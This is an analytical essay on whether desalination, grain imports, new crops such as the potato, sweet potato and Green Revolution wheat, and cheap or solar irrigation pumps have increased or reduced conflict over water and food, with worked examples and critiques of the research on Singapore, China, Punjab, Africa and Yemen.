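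Singapore is a small island with no large rivers, and for decades it piped much of its water from the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor under two agreements signed in 1961 and 1962. The second lasts until 2061 and lets Singapore buy river water for 3 sen per 1,000 gallons, a small fraction of a US cent per cubic metre. Malaysia wanted a much higher price. Singapore considered the demands unreasonable and believed Malaysia was using water to win concessions on other issues.

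Singapore began supplying recycled wastewater in 2003 and opened its first large desalination plant in 2005. When its first water agreement with Malaysia expired in 2011, Singapore did not renew it. Recycling and desalination had given Singapore a better alternative if negotiations failed.

A better alternative to a water agreement can reduce both conflict and cooperation, as an invented example shows. Suppose a coastal country buys 100 million cubic metres of water a year from its neighbour, which can supply it at a cost of $0.10 per cubic metre. Without that water, the coastal country would have to ration, at a cost of $2.00 for each missing cubic metre. The agreement is therefore worth $190 million a year to the two countries together, and the neighbour can demand a large part of that by threatening to cut off the supply.

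If the coastal country can then get water from the sea for $0.50, the agreement is worth only $40 million. The threat of a cut-off is much weaker, so there is less to fight over, but cooperation also brings less benefit. If the agreement costs the coastal country $50 million a year in political concessions and preparations for a cut-off, it will do better to build desalination plants and leave the agreement.

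In some cases, Walschot and Katz found less conflict and less cooperation over water. Israel had been negotiating to import water from Turkey but dropped the idea once its desalination plants were running. Cyprus and Northern Cyprus discussed building a plant together or selling desalinated water to the north, but Turkey laid an undersea pipeline to the north instead. The two sides then dealt with each other less over water, and there was little conflict.

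In the case of Singapore and Malaysia, however, Walschot and Katz judge that conflict over water grew after desalination began, with harsher rhetoric and accusations from both sides. The event counts barely support this, with seven hostile events in the 15 years before desalination and eight in the years afterwards, up to 2018. Desalination may also have been more a result of the dispute than a cause, because Singapore sped up its plans when negotiations went badly. Without an alternative, Singapore would have needed Malaysia's consent to replace a supply that expired in 2011, and the dispute could have become much worse.

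Desalination mainly strengthens the bargaining position of whichever side has a coast. Singapore, for example, could give up its water agreement with Johor. A country upstream can usually put pressure on those downstream by holding back the river or polluting it, but desalination weakens this pressure because downstream countries are more likely to have a coast. An inland population, such as the Palestinian towns in the West Bank hills, may still need its neighbour as much as before, or more if the neighbour now sells it desalinated water.

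### Water in the form of wheat

Wars between states over water were rare long before desalination. Walschot and Katz cite research finding that large-scale violence over shared water is unusual and cooperation is far more common, although smaller disputes seem to be increasing. The absence of a water war since 2005 is therefore weak evidence that desalination prevented one.

The British geographer Tony Allan argued that another substitute, imported grain, had already eased the pressure on water in the Middle East. A country that imports grain doesn't need the water to grow it. Allan called the water used to produce traded food "virtual water". He thought governments in the region had quietly made up for their water shortages this way since the 1970s, and had avoided both wars and unpopular reforms.

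Water and wheat prices support his argument. Even at Hassyan's price, the desalinated water needed to grow wheat costs more than the wheat usually sells for. Imported wheat was a cheaper substitute for river water than desalination, and it was available decades earlier. By the time desalination became cheap, water for growing grain was already worth little because grain could be imported.

Weinberg's colleague Hammond estimated that growing one person's food takes at most 200 gallons of water a day. At that rate, growing food for Jordan's 11.3 million people would take about 3.1 billion cubic metres a year. Jordan uses only about 1 billion for all purposes, and half of that goes to homes, leaving about 0.5 billion for everything else. By this estimate, food imports save Jordan roughly 2.6 billion cubic metres a year, more than eight times what the Aqaba plant will make.

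It is harder to show that these imports prevented wars. Israel and Syria clashed over the sources of the Jordan in 1965 and 1966, and have not fought a comparable battle over water since. This fits Allan's account, but Israel has also held the Banias springs since 1967, so Syria could no longer divert their water. Wars over water were also rare in regions that grew their own grain, so imports can't be the main explanation everywhere. Fearon's point that both sides usually do better with a deal than a war applies to rivers whether or not the countries sharing them import wheat.

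Virtual water also can't supply households. Many homes in Amman get water one day a week regardless of how much grain Jordan imports, and the recent dispute with Israel is largely about supplying homes like these. Desalination helps most with this need, in cities whose residents can pay more for water than farmers can. Wheat imports reduced demand on the rivers by replacing water for farming, and they were cheap only because farmers in other countries were growing much more than their own people ate.

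## Higher crop yields, from the potato to the Green Revolution

The higher yields that made wheat imports cheap might also reduce conflict more directly. Hungry people have less to lose by rebelling, and armies have often fought over farmland. But a bigger harvest can feed a bigger army or give raiders more to steal. The best evidence that higher yields bring peace comes from two American crops that reached Europe and Asia in the sixteenth century.

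### Potatoes and European battles

Potatoes produce many more calories per acre than wheat and tolerate cold better. Europeans treated them as a curiosity at first, but farmers in England were growing them widely by the 1690s. A century later, potatoes were an important field crop in France, Austria and Russia.

In *The Long-Run Effects of Agricultural Productivity on Conflict, 1400–1900*, Iyigun, Mueller and colleagues (2019) used the potato to test whether a permanent rise in yields reduces fighting. They listed 3,968 battles in Europe, North Africa and the Near East, then dropped the naval and colonial ones, which left about 2,500. They divided the region into squares 400 kilometres wide and scored how well each square's climate suits potatoes. Then they compared how the number of battles changed after 1700 in more suitable and less suitable squares. For example, if battles fell from five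 to two in more suitable squares and from four to three in less suitable ones, they would estimate that the potato had prevented two battles.

After 1700, a square that was one standard deviation more suitable for potatoes had an estimated 1.74 fewer battles every 50 years than it otherwise would have had, a very large effect given that the average square had only 1.79. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.3 to 3.2 fewer battles. Fewer conflicts broke out, but those that did were no shorter. An earlier version of the study, *The Long-run Effects of Agricultural Productivity on Conflict, 1400-1900* (2017), found that the effect lasted roughly two centuries and attributed it to a fall in civil conflicts.

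Potatoes could have reduced fighting by making land less valuable. Iyigun and colleagues cite estimates of 0.2 to 0.8 for the demand elasticity of food. At 0.5, if every farm grows 10 percent more food, each field earns 9 percent less than before, so there is less to gain from seizing it. Wages also buy more food, so people give up more when they leave work to fight. Potatoes reduced conflict about as much in ordinary years as in years with cold winters, so cold winters do not seem to explain the result.

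The period-by-period estimates are less convincing than the overall result. This table expresses them as numbers of battles. It compares two squares, one of which is one standard deviation more suitable than the other, and shows how the difference in battles between them changed from its level in 1401–1450.

| Period | Change in the gap, in battles |
| --- | --- |
| 1451–1500 | 0.0 |
| 1501–1550 | +0.4 |
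| 1551–1600 | +3.1 |
| 1601–1650 | +0.7 |
| 1651–1700 | +1.7 |
| 1701–1750 | −0.1 |
| 1751–1800 | −0.4 |
| 1801–1850 | −2.2 |
| 1851–1900 | −0.2 |

None of these figures is statistically significant individually. The average is about +1.0 for the six periods up to 1700 (counting 1401–1450 as zero) and −0.75 for the four afterwards, and the difference between them is the estimated effect of 1.74. More than half of that effect therefore comes from extra battles in potato country before 1700. Some of the decline may have been a return to normal after two violent periods. By 1851–1900, when potatoes were a staple across much of Europe, the gap had almost returned to its early fifteenth-century level, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent reduction in conflict.

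The effect of potatoes is also hard to separate from that of other crops. Across the squares, suitability for potatoes and for wheat have a correlation of 0.96, so good potato land is nearly always good wheat land. Iyigun and colleagues adjust for older crops, and the result barely changes when they also adjust for latitude, longitude, elevation or rivers. When they adjust for other American crops as well, the estimate falls by more than a quarter, and its p-value rises from about 0.02 to 0.10. Potatoes probably did reduce conflict, but the true effect may be much smaller than 1.74 battles.

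### Sweet potatoes and Chinese revolts

The evidence from China is better because it links a specific crop to a specific cause of revolt. Sweet potatoes survive drought better than rice or wheat. Jia (2014), in *Weather Shocks, Sweet Potatoes and Peasant Revolts in Historical China*, studied 267 prefectures over four centuries. Before sweet potatoes arrived, an exceptional drought raised the chance of a peasant revolt in a prefecture by about 0.7 percentage points, to more than twice the average. After they arrived, such a drought raised the chance by only about 0.2 points.

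The sweet potato's spread through China helps to rule out other explanations. Merchants brought it from Southeast Asia because they had noticed that it survived droughts. It reached many southern provinces between the 1570s and the 1630s, but the north only in the mid-eighteenth century. In the working-paper version of the study, Jia (2011) found that how early a province adopted sweet potatoes was unrelated to how often its peasants had revolted before. Jia also tested maize, another American crop but one less resistant to drought, and found that it had no significant effect on the link between drought and revolt. Maize should have had a similar effect if sweet potatoes had appeared to weaken that link only because forward-looking provinces adopted new crops early.

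Even the poorest farmers could grow sweet potatoes, which tolerated sandy soil, needed no expensive equipment and fitted between the rice and wheat seasons. Families who could afford rice or wheat preferred it, but survived on sweet potatoes when those crops failed. *Climate Shocks, State Capacity, and Peasant Uprisings in North China* (2015) found that drought led to uprisings mainly by causing severe famine, which supports this explanation.

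Jia's data count revolts but do not measure their size. Most were local, and the government soon suppressed them. Sweet potatoes could prevent many of these small revolts without preventing the deadliest one, the Taiping Rebellion. It killed at least 20 million people in the 1850s and 1860s, even though the crop had reached nearly every province by the 1760s.

Population growth may also have used up part of the gain. China had about 65 million people in 1398 and 430 million in 1850, although historians do not know how much of the increase sweet potatoes caused. On the North China Plain, Xiao (2015) found that revolts began to follow year-to-year and decade-to-decade changes in the weather only around 1800, when cropland per person had fallen to a dangerously low level. Sweet potatoes had arrived there decades earlier. They may have made each drought less dangerous while also helping the population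 grow, which left people closer to hunger.

### The seeds of the Green Revolution

In the 1960s, governments and foundations set out to raise yields partly to prevent revolutions. William Gaud, who ran the US foreign aid agency, coined the term "Green Revolution" in 1968 as a contrast to a violent red one. The American wheat breeder Norman Borlaug won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970 for his part in the Green Revolution. In his Nobel lecture, he called the new crops a temporary success that gave humanity a breathing space, much as Weinberg had said technological fixes could buy time.

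Many people in the 1960s expected mass starvation. India suffered severe droughts in 1965 and 1966 and relied on American wheat. In *Famine 1975!* (1967), William and Paul Paddock argued that the United States should stop sending food to countries they thought were beyond saving, including India. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency measures governments took.

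Traditional wheat and rice have long stems. When farmers add a lot of nitrogen fertilizer, the heads grow so heavy that the plants fall over and much of the grain rots. Breeders crossed traditional varieties with dwarf ones to get plants with short, stiff stems. These plants could carry heavier heads and put more of their growth into grain. Many of the new varieties also matured faster or grew well in different seasons, so farmers could harvest two crops a year from the same field.

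The new seeds needed nitrogen to produce these harvests, and much of it came from the Haber-Bosch process. They also needed water at the right times, because a plant short of water can't use extra fertilizer. A farmer with a canal or a well could buy fertilizer knowing the crop would probably repay the cost. For a farmer who depended on rain, a dry year could mean losing both the crop and the money borrowed to grow it.

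International research centres developed most of the early varieties. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines opened in 1960, and its breeders were soon making over 2,500 crosses a year, compared with a few dozen in India's national programme. The centres gave their varieties away, and farmers could save seed from one harvest to plant or sell to neighbours. The seeds therefore spread cheaply, but someone still had to pay for fertilizer and irrigation canals.

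Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, measured the effect of high-yielding crop varieties in 90 developing countries. Breeders released improved varieties of different crops in different years, so Gollin and colleagues could compare crops that had new varieties with crops that did not yet. Annual yield growth rose by as much as 1.3 percentage points for some crops. They estimated each country's gain based on the mix of crops it had grown before the Green Revolution, and found that overall the new varieties raised food crop yields by 44 percent between 1965 and 2010.

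By one estimate, if the Green Revolution had started ten years later, income per person in 2010 would have been 17 percent lower, a loss of $1,273 a year. The developing world would also have had 223 million more people, because higher yields reduced birth rates. There was no sign that population growth cancelled out the extra food, as it may partly have done in China. These estimates depend on comparing countries that differed in many ways besides their crops, so the figure for yields is more reliable than the one for income.

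The famine forecasts were badly wrong. India's wheat harvest rose from 6 million tons in 1947 to 17 million in 1968, and although famines killed many people in the 1970s, notably in Bangladesh, the death toll was nowhere near hundreds of millions. The forecasters had also treated two terrible monsoons as part of the trend. Some of the recovery came from a return to normal rain, so the new seeds were only part of the reason that the famines were smaller than Ehrlich and the Paddocks predicted.

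### Who gained

Harvests rose first in places that already had water. Gollin and colleagues describe a massive and almost immediate increase in Asia's irrigated rice regions and in the main wheat regions of Asia and Latin America. Other places gained little from the early research, partly because breeders improved crops such as cassava and sorghum later and less.

Within a country, higher yields could make some farmers poorer. Suppose new seeds double the harvest on a district's irrigated farms, and the price of grain falls from $100 to $80 a tonne. An irrigated farm's harvest rises from 10 tonnes to 20, but the farm spends an extra $300 on fertilizer and water. A dry farm still harvests 10 tonnes, so its revenue falls from $1,000 to $800.

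| Household | Yearly income before | Yearly income after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner of an irrigated farm | $1,000 | $1,300 |
| Owner of a dry farm | $1,000 | $800 |
| Tenant on an irrigated farm, whose landlord raises the rent from $500 to $800 | $500 | $500 |
| Labourer who earns $200 and buys 1.2 tonnes of grain | $80 left after buying grain | $104 left after buying grain |

The district as a whole is richer, but the dry farmer has lost a fifth of his income, and the tenant has gained only cheaper food. The labourer is better off if there is still as much work. Growing two crops a year and harvesting more takes more labour, which tends to raise wages, while tractors reduce the need for labour and tend to lower them. If tractors replace a fifth of the labourer's work, he has only $64 left after buying grain and is worse off than before.

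Food buyers in cities also gained, as did labourers who moved to districts where farmers needed workers. Punjab's farmers, for example, hired many migrants from poorer states such as Bihar. Grain prices in India fell less than they would have in a free market, because the government bought wheat and rice at guaranteed prices. This protected farmers who had grain to sell but reduced the benefit to people who had to buy it.

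### Frankel's warning

Francine Frankel, an American political scientist, studied five Indian districts that had adopted the new methods early. In *India's Green Revolution* (1971), she found that large farmers had gained most because they could afford wells and machinery. Many small farmers had gained little, and some tenants faced higher rents or eviction. Labourers often earned more, but they saw their employers getting rich much faster. Frankel warned that the old ties between landowners and the poor were breaking down and that radical movements could take advantage. India's Home Ministry had given a similar warning in 1969.

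Violence in Thanjavur, a rice district that Frankel studied, already gave some support to this. Labourers there demanded higher wages, and in December 1968 a landlords' gang burned 44 people alive in the village of Kilvenmani, most of them women and children from labourers' families. The dispute was partly about who should share in the larger harvests, although labourers in the district had been organizing against landlords for decades.

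A peasant uprising also began at Naxalbari in West Bengal in 1967, and gave India's Maoist rebels the name Naxalites. But the new seeds had barely reached India by then, and the rebels' complaints about land and tenancy were much older.

Frankel's prediction mostly proved wrong. The Maoist insurgency became strongest in the forests of central and eastern India, where farmers had little irrigation and few of the new seeds. The rural poor never staged a comparable revolt in the main Green Revolution districts. Small farmers usually adopted the new varieties a few years after large ones. Peter Hazell and C. Ramasamy studied villages in the North Arcot district of Tamil Nadu in the 1970s and again in the 1980s, and found that small farmers and labourers had shared in the gains. Frankel described the early years accurately, but the inequality she saw did not keep growing everywhere.

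Maoist districts had low crop yields, which suggests that missing out on new technology may be more dangerous for a region than adopting it unequally. Ang and Gupta (2018), in *Agricultural yield and conflict*, found that civil conflict has been more likely since 1960 in countries where potential crop yields vary more from place to place. They measured potential yields from natural conditions, so fighting could not have caused the differences. But Maoist districts were also remote, badly governed and home to many tribal communities that had lost land to mines and forestry, so low yields are only one possible cause of the insurgency.

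Much of the conflict between farmers and the state moved into ordinary politics. *Technology in Agriculture and Religious Conflict* (Bhattacharya, 2024) cites work by Aditya Dasgupta linking the new seeds to the decline of the Congress party, which had governed India since independence. Farmers with more grain to sell had more reason to organize over prices. In the 1980s, large farmers' unions demanded higher crop prices, cheap electricity and debt relief. The protesters were often the people who had gained most from the Green Revolution, whereas Frankel had expected trouble from those who had gained least.

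### Hindu-Muslim riots

Bhattacharya tested whether the Green Revolution increased religious violence. Religious riots can have economic causes, because politicians find it easier to stir up hatred when people have lost work. The study used data on riots between Hindus and Muslims in about 270 districts from 1957 to 1985. The data come from reports in *The Times of India*, which probably missed many small incidents.

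Districts did not adopt the new seed at random, so Bhattacharya used each district's irrigation in 1966 to predict how much of the seed its farmers planted after 1967. Irrigation predicts planting because the government directed the seed to districts that already had water. A fully irrigated district would have planted about 35 percent more of its farmland with the new varieties than a district with no irrigation. This approach works if irrigated and dry districts would otherwise have had the same trend in riots. Bhattacharya found no sign that their trends differed before 1967, but market towns may also have grown faster in irrigated districts afterwards.

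| Outcome | Direction of the estimate | Approximate p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a riot took place | More riots | 0.07 |
| Number of riots | More riots | 0.07 |
| Whether anyone was killed | More deaths | 0.18 |
| Number of people killed | More deaths | 0.18 |
| Length of riots | Longer riots | 0.04 |

Only the effect on the length of riots is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The estimate is an increase of about 1 percent for each additional percentage point of farmland under the new seeds. The average district gained 23 percentage points, so its increase would be closer to 30 percent than to the 1 percent Bhattacharya describes. Riots in the data typically lasted one or two days, so a 1 percent increase is about 20 minutes.

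However, the result mostly reflects whether a riot happened at all, rather than how long it lasted. Bhattacharya added 0.01 to each district's yearly total of riot days before taking the logarithm, so that the calculation could include the 97 percent of cases with no riot. On this scale, going from no riot to a one-day riot counts as an increase of 4.6, while going from one day to two counts as only 0.7. The direct test of whether a riot happened has a p-value of 0.07.

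Bhattacharya calls the other four estimates "suggestive". All four point towards more violence, but this is weaker support than it looks because they measure the same riots in different ways. A single riot with several deaths would raise all five measures. Testing five outcomes also makes it more likely that at least one will pass the significance threshold by chance. If the outcomes were independent and the seeds had no effect, that chance would be 23 percent. Bhattacharya's reported averages also conflict with the database, since they imply about 3,800 riots and the database contains only 1,192 over a longer period.

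Bhattacharya's proposed explanation is that tractors and other machines replaced farm workers, who then had less to lose by rioting. This would fit Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model, in which technology that mainly benefits owners of capital leads to more conflict. The abstract of *Technology In Agriculture And Religious Conflict* (2025) presents the fall in demand for labour as established, but the estimated fall in the number of cultivators has a p-value of about 0.3, and the estimated fall in total farm labour is close to zero. Most Hindu-Muslim riots also took place in towns, so displaced workers would have had to move there or affect urban politics in some other way. The Green Revolution may have increased religious riots, but the study is weak evidence that it did.

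### Punjab in the 1980s

Punjab gained more from the new wheat than almost any other Indian state, and then suffered an insurgency that killed more than 20,000 people between the early 1980s and the early 1990s. Militants wanted an independent state, Khalistan, for the Sikhs, who make up most of Punjab's population. Hindu-Muslim riots are a poor measure of conflict in Punjab because nearly all its Muslims left for Pakistan when Britain divided India in 1947.

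In *The Violence of the Green Revolution* (1991), the Indian activist Vandana Shiva argued that the new farming had caused much of this violence. It made farmers depend on purchased seed, fertilizer and credit, and increased competition for water. Jia summarizes her as arguing that the technology mainly helped the rich while the poor could not afford it. Costs did rise in the 1970s, many militants came from farming families, and educated young men often could not find the office jobs they expected.

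Water is the strongest part of Shiva's case. In 1966 the Indian government split Punjab and created the neighbouring state of Haryana, which then claimed a share of Punjab's rivers. In 1976 the central government awarded each state 3.5 million acre-feet a year from the Ravi and Beas rivers. Haryana needed a new canal through Punjab to use its full share. When Prime Minister Indira Gandhi started work on the canal in April 1982, the main Sikh party, the Akali Dal, launched a campaign to stop it. A few months later, the party joined forces with the militant preacher Jarnail Singh Bhindranwale in a wider movement.

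The new seeds had made food more plentiful, but they had also made this water much more valuable to the farmers on both sides. At Weinberg's rate of roughly a cubic metre of water per kilogram, Haryana's award of about 4.3 billion cubic metres could grow 4.3 million tonnes of wheat a year, equal to a quarter of India's 1968 wheat harvest. Before the high-yielding varieties, the same water would have grown far less.

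The political explanation starts with the central government. The political scientist Paul Brass emphasized Indira Gandhi's efforts to weaken opponents in the states and concentrate power in Delhi. Her Congress party competed with the Akali Dal for votes and is widely believed to have encouraged Bhindranwale at first to divide the Sikhs. The Akali Dal had been asking for more autonomy for Punjab since 1973. It also had religious demands and wanted control of Chandigarh, the capital Punjab shared with Haryana.

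The worst violence followed events in 1984 that had little to do with farming. In June the army attacked Bhindranwale and his followers inside the Golden Temple in Amritsar, the holiest Sikh shrine. Two of Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards murdered her in October, and mobs then killed about 3,000 Sikhs, mostly in Delhi. These events gave many young Sikhs a reason to join the militants.

Haryana had the same new seeds as Punjab, many of the same problems with debt and rising costs, and an equally strong interest in the water, but no insurgency. Most of its people were Hindus, and the state did not have Punjab's religious and political conflict with Delhi. Shiva's explanation cannot account for the difference without some additional factor.

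The insurgency ended without a settlement over water, which is further evidence against water as the main cause. Militants killed canal workers in 1988 and two senior engineers in 1990, after which construction stopped. By about 1993, a harsh police campaign and a loss of public support had defeated the militants. Neither state had accepted a division of the rivers, the canal was unfinished, and farmers were still growing the new wheat. The two states have continued the dispute in court ever since. The Green Revolution probably worsened the dispute over the rivers, which gave the Akali Dal a popular cause at a critical time. But the dispute does not seem to have been enough to start the insurgency or keep it going.

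### More food and more fighting in Africa

Most of the evidence so far links hunger to violence, but armed groups also need food. In *Food Abundance and Violent Conflict in Africa*, Koren (2018) compared local wheat and maize yields with conflict and found more violence where yields were higher. The data cover 1998 to 2008 and divide Africa into more than 10,600 small squares, according to Dartmouth's *Food Abundance Driving Conflict in Africa, Not Food Scarcity* (2018).

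Many African armies and rebel groups have no reliable supply line, so they take food where they are. Soldiers without state supplies move towards farming areas, and rebels go there to eat or to make money from the crops. Farmers form militias to protect their harvests, and herders sometimes raid farms to replace lost animals. In an interview with Gheevarghese in *Food security*, Koren said that feeding recruits with local food mattered more to rebels than crop prices, because war makes trade hard.

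Fighting also destroys crops, so a simple comparison could hide the effect of food on violence. Koren therefore used drought to predict yields, because fighting doesn't affect rainfall. This approach assumes that drought affects fighting only through local wheat and maize yields. But drought also dries out pasture, drives people away and reduces the harvests of other crops. If fighters left an area because its people and cattle had gone, Koren would wrongly attribute the calm to a shortage of grain.

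Harvests had the opposite effect in the Philippines. *Climate Change, Agricultural Production and Civil Conflict* (Crost, Duquennois and colleagues, 2018) found that extra rain in the dry season increased harvests and reduced conflict, while extra rain in the wet season damaged crops and increased conflict. Because the effect of rain on conflict reversed between seasons, the harvest is a better explanation than the rain itself.

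The two results could both be right. Suppose rebels live off ten villages, and one has an unusually good harvest. The rebels will go to that village, so there will be more violence where there is more food, even if total violence is unchanged. If all ten have good harvests, fewer young men may join the rebels. Koren's result is better evidence about where armed groups fight than about how much fighting a country would have if food became permanently cheaper.

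### Why potatoes and Indian wheat may have differed

The studies measured different kinds of violence, so they do not establish that potatoes brought peace and the Green Revolution brought violence. Iyigun and colleagues counted battles of many kinds over five centuries, and Bhattacharya counted Hindu-Muslim riots over 29 years. If the new wheat made rural revolts rarer, as its promoters hoped, Bhattacharya's count would not show it. The potato might also have increased some kind of town riot that never appeared in a list of battles.

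The crops also differed in who could grow them. European peasants could plant potatoes in a garden, and Chinese peasants could plant sweet potatoes on poor soil. Families ate the extra food themselves, so they gained even if they had no money and lived far from a market. The new wheat benefited farmers who had water and could buy fertilizer. Jia suggests that this difference is why the earlier crops calmed unrest and the new wheat, by Shiva's account, increased it. The idea is plausible, but nobody has tested it by comparing cheap and expensive crops in the same place.

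Potatoes are also harder to steal. An army can empty a barn of wheat in an hour, but it has to dig potatoes out of the ground. Some historians think this helped peasants survive when soldiers passed through. The digging did not always keep armies away. Prussian and Austrian troops spent so much of their war of 1778–79 foraging that people called it the Potato War. Still, a crop that is hard to carry off should attract fewer of the armed groups that Koren describes.

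The most important difference may be how the crops affected the value of the contested land and water. Potatoes spread across a continent without irrigation, and if they made food cheaper everywhere, they reduced the value of farmland. The new wheat reached irrigated districts first, while government purchases supported its price, so it made irrigated land and water more valuable. Punjab and Haryana disagreed about their rivers before they had much of the new seed, and the larger harvests gave both a stronger reason not to compromise. Farmers drilled wells when they wanted more water than the canals could supply.

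## Cheaper pumps and the draining of shared groundwater

A farmer's well usually draws on an aquifer that also lies under the neighbours' land. No one can reserve a share of the water, so whatever one farmer pumps is lost to the others. Economists call this a tragedy of the commons, and it can leave everyone worse off when energy gets cheaper.

### Ten farmers and one aquifer

Suppose ten farmers share an aquifer, and an extra cubic metre of water would earn any of them $0.12. Pumping it lowers the water table slightly, so everyone must lift water from deeper in later years, and the shallowest wells run dry sooner. The damage comes to $0.20, spread evenly among the ten, so the farmer who pumps bears only $0.02.

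| Per extra cubic metre | Energy costs $0.11 | Energy costs $0.03 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value to the user | $0.12 | $0.12 |
| User's own cost (energy plus $0.02 of damage) | $0.13 | $0.05 |
| User's gain or loss | −$0.01 | +$0.07 |
| Full cost (energy plus $0.20 of damage) | $0.31 | $0.23 |

Nobody pumps the extra water when energy costs $0.11, but everyone does at $0.03, even though the full cost is then almost twice what the water is worth. The full cost would be $0.20 even if energy were free.

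If every farmer pumps an extra 10,000 cubic metres a year, each earns $900 after energy costs but suffers $2,000 of damage, a net loss of $1,100. A farmer who alone chose not to pump the extra water would give up the $900 and avoid only $200 of damage.

Cheap energy also makes the farmers' existing pumping cheaper. If each already pumped 10,000 cubic metres for more valuable crops, the lower price would save each $800 a year. With the extra pumping, they end up $300 worse off than before. If they could all agree not to pump more, they would keep the $800.

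### Free electricity in Punjab

Since 1997, except for a few years in the early 2000s, Punjab has given farmers free electricity to run their tubewells, which are narrow drilled wells with pumps. Many Indian electricity boards charged farmers a flat fee instead of metering their use, because it was hard to meter so many wells. Under a flat fee, an extra hour of pumping already cost the farmer nothing, so the 1997 change did not make extra pumping cheaper.

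PANJ Foundation's *Groundwater Governance in Punjab* (2024) counts 36 tubewells per square kilometre of farmland and shows how far the water table has fallen:

| Year | Share of Punjab with groundwater more than 10 metres down |
| --- | --- |
| 1989 | 14.8% |
| 1997 | 28% |
| 2002 | 44% |
| 2008 | 61% |
| 2019 | 68% |

An area where the water table drops from 15 metres to 30 was already in the count, so the water table may have kept falling despite the slower rise after 2008. Besides free electricity, the government's guaranteed price for rice contributes to the problem by encouraging farmers to flood their fields, even though the state is fairly dry.

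In 2025–26 Punjab pumped 26.32 billion cubic metres of groundwater, 52 percent more than the 17.29 billion that officials consider sustainable, according to Down To Earth's *Punjab's groundwater crisis*. The excess of 9 billion cubic metres is about 30 times the water that Dubai's Hassyan desalination plant will produce in a year, and twice the river water that Punjab and Haryana were each awarded in 1976.

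The official ratio of pumping to sustainable supply fell from 164 percent in an earlier assessment by the Central Ground Water Board to 156 percent in 2025 and 152 percent in the latest one. The most recent drop occurred because officials raised their estimate of the sustainable supply. Pumping increased slightly over the same period, from the 26.27 billion cubic metres that NDTV's *Punjab's Farmers Dig Deeper As Groundwater Levels Keep Falling* gives for 2025.

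### Solar pumps in India

A solar pump is expensive to install but costs almost nothing to run. India had about 12,000 of them in 2013 and 500,000 by the end of 2022, according to NCAP, an Indian institute for agricultural policy. Mongabay-India's *Running on sunshine but running out of water* (2025) reports that a government scheme has now installed over a million. Solar pumps made up only 2.3 percent of India's irrigation pumps in 2022, so they can't have caused much of the depletion so far.

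The effect of cheaper pumps depends on the aquifer. *Solar irrigation in India* (Gupta, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 814 farmers before and after they got solar pumps. In districts with shallow groundwater, such as Keonjhar in the east, farmers increased the area they cropped by 31 to 54 percent and their profits by 69 to 80 percent. The extra pumping may do little harm if rain refills the aquifer each year. In dry Rajasthan, some farmers have abandoned pumps because the groundwater fell below the 400 feet the pumps could reach, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Powering Farms or Draining Aquifers*. Poorer farmers there could not afford stronger pumps.

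The state of Gujarat has tried to give farmers with solar pumps a reason to pump less by buying their spare electricity for 7 rupees per kWh. In Anand district, 1 kWh lifts roughly 5 to 9 cubic metres of water, so pumping a cubic metre costs these farmers about 0.7 to 1.5 rupees in lost sales. Farmers on the ordinary grid pay 0.6 rupees per kWh, or about a tenth of a rupee per cubic metre.

In *Do grid-connected solar irrigation pumps help promote groundwater sustainability?*, Alam, Varshney and colleagues estimated that solar farmers in Anand applied 608 millimetres less water to their fields in 2021–22 than similar farmers without solar, and 556 millimetres less the next year. The district average was 1,800 to 2,000 millimetres. They found no significant difference in Botad, where wells run dry before energy becomes the limit.

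The saving for the aquifer is probably smaller than these figures suggest. In the unadjusted data, Anand's solar farmers used 34 percent less water per hectare in the first year, but they also irrigated about a quarter more land, mostly by selling water to neighbours. Multiplying these averages gives a total water use only about 17 percent lower. The study also compared only one solar power line with one ordinary line in each district, so other differences between the villages could explain the result. A wider evaluation of the scheme by Varshney, Mukherji and colleagues (2026), in *Solar Irrigation and Just Energy Transitions in Agriculture*, found that solar farmers' energy use for pumping grew more slowly in the dry season but not in the monsoon.

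### Yemen before and after solar

In Yemen, diesel became scarce shortly before solar pumps became common, so the effects of both expensive and cheap energy on groundwater should be visible there. The price of diesel doubled in July 2014, when the government removed subsidies, and rose about tenfold in the first half of 2015 as the civil war spread. *Groundwater depletion clouds Yemen's solar energy revolution* (Nimmo and Darbyshire, 2021) tracked groundwater with satellites that detect small changes in the Earth's gravity. Groundwater in western Yemen recovered between 2013 and 2017. From 2018, it fell to its lowest level since the records began in 2002, even though rainfall was well above normal.

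Nimmo and Darbyshire hypothesize that solar pumps caused the fall. Nobody has a reliable national count of the pumps, and the recovery began before the price of diesel doubled.

For *Solar-powered irrigation as a curse for vulnerable water basins?*, Aklan and Lackner (2025) surveyed 88 farmers around the capital, Sana'a. The water table there fell from 30 metres below ground in the 1970s to between 200 and 1,200 metres by 2012. The area had no solar pumps in 2012, but by 2020 they made up 31 percent of its pumps. Yet Aklan and Lackner report that groundwater levels stabilized during the war, because farmers ran their diesel pumps less and the rains of 2019 and 2020 were heavy. Both studies therefore suggest that expensive diesel protected the groundwater, but they differ on whether solar pumps had begun to drain it by 2020.

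Solar power can also disrupt an existing way of sharing water. Many wells around Sana'a have several owners, who take turns by the hour. A solar pump delivers more water at noon than in the early morning, so owners with equal hours no longer get equal amounts of water. More than a quarter of the farmers surveyed hesitated to adopt solar for this reason.

### Depletion and violence

The evidence that cheap pumping drains aquifers is much better than the evidence that it leads to violence. Nimmo and Darbyshire cite a 2014 estimate that water conflicts killed 2,500 people a year in Yemen, but they also cite a warning, in a report for the British aid ministry, that stressing such conflicts undervalues good local management. The estimate predates nearly all of Yemen's solar pumps, and a single figure cannot show whether deaths rise as the water table falls.

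In Punjab, the area where groundwater lies deep grew fastest between 1997 and 2008, after the insurgency had ended, and no similar insurgency followed. One possible reason is that a farmer whose well fails can rarely tell which neighbours drained it, and can often drill deeper instead of fighting. Researchers may also have missed some violence. Döring (2020) points out in *Come Rain, or Come Wells* that statistical studies of water and communal conflict have relied heavily on rainfall, which is a poor measure of the water available from wells.

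The best evidence on smaller disputes comes from a physical limit on cheap pumps. A surface pump works by suction, so air pressure limits its lift to about 10 metres in theory and 8 in practice. To reach deeper water, a farmer needs a much more expensive pump that pushes water up from inside the well. *Wells, Water, and Welfare* (Sekhri 2014) compared Indian villages where the water table was slightly shallower than 8 metres with villages where it was slightly deeper. These villages should otherwise be similar, so a sudden difference at 8 metres is probably due to the cost of pumping.

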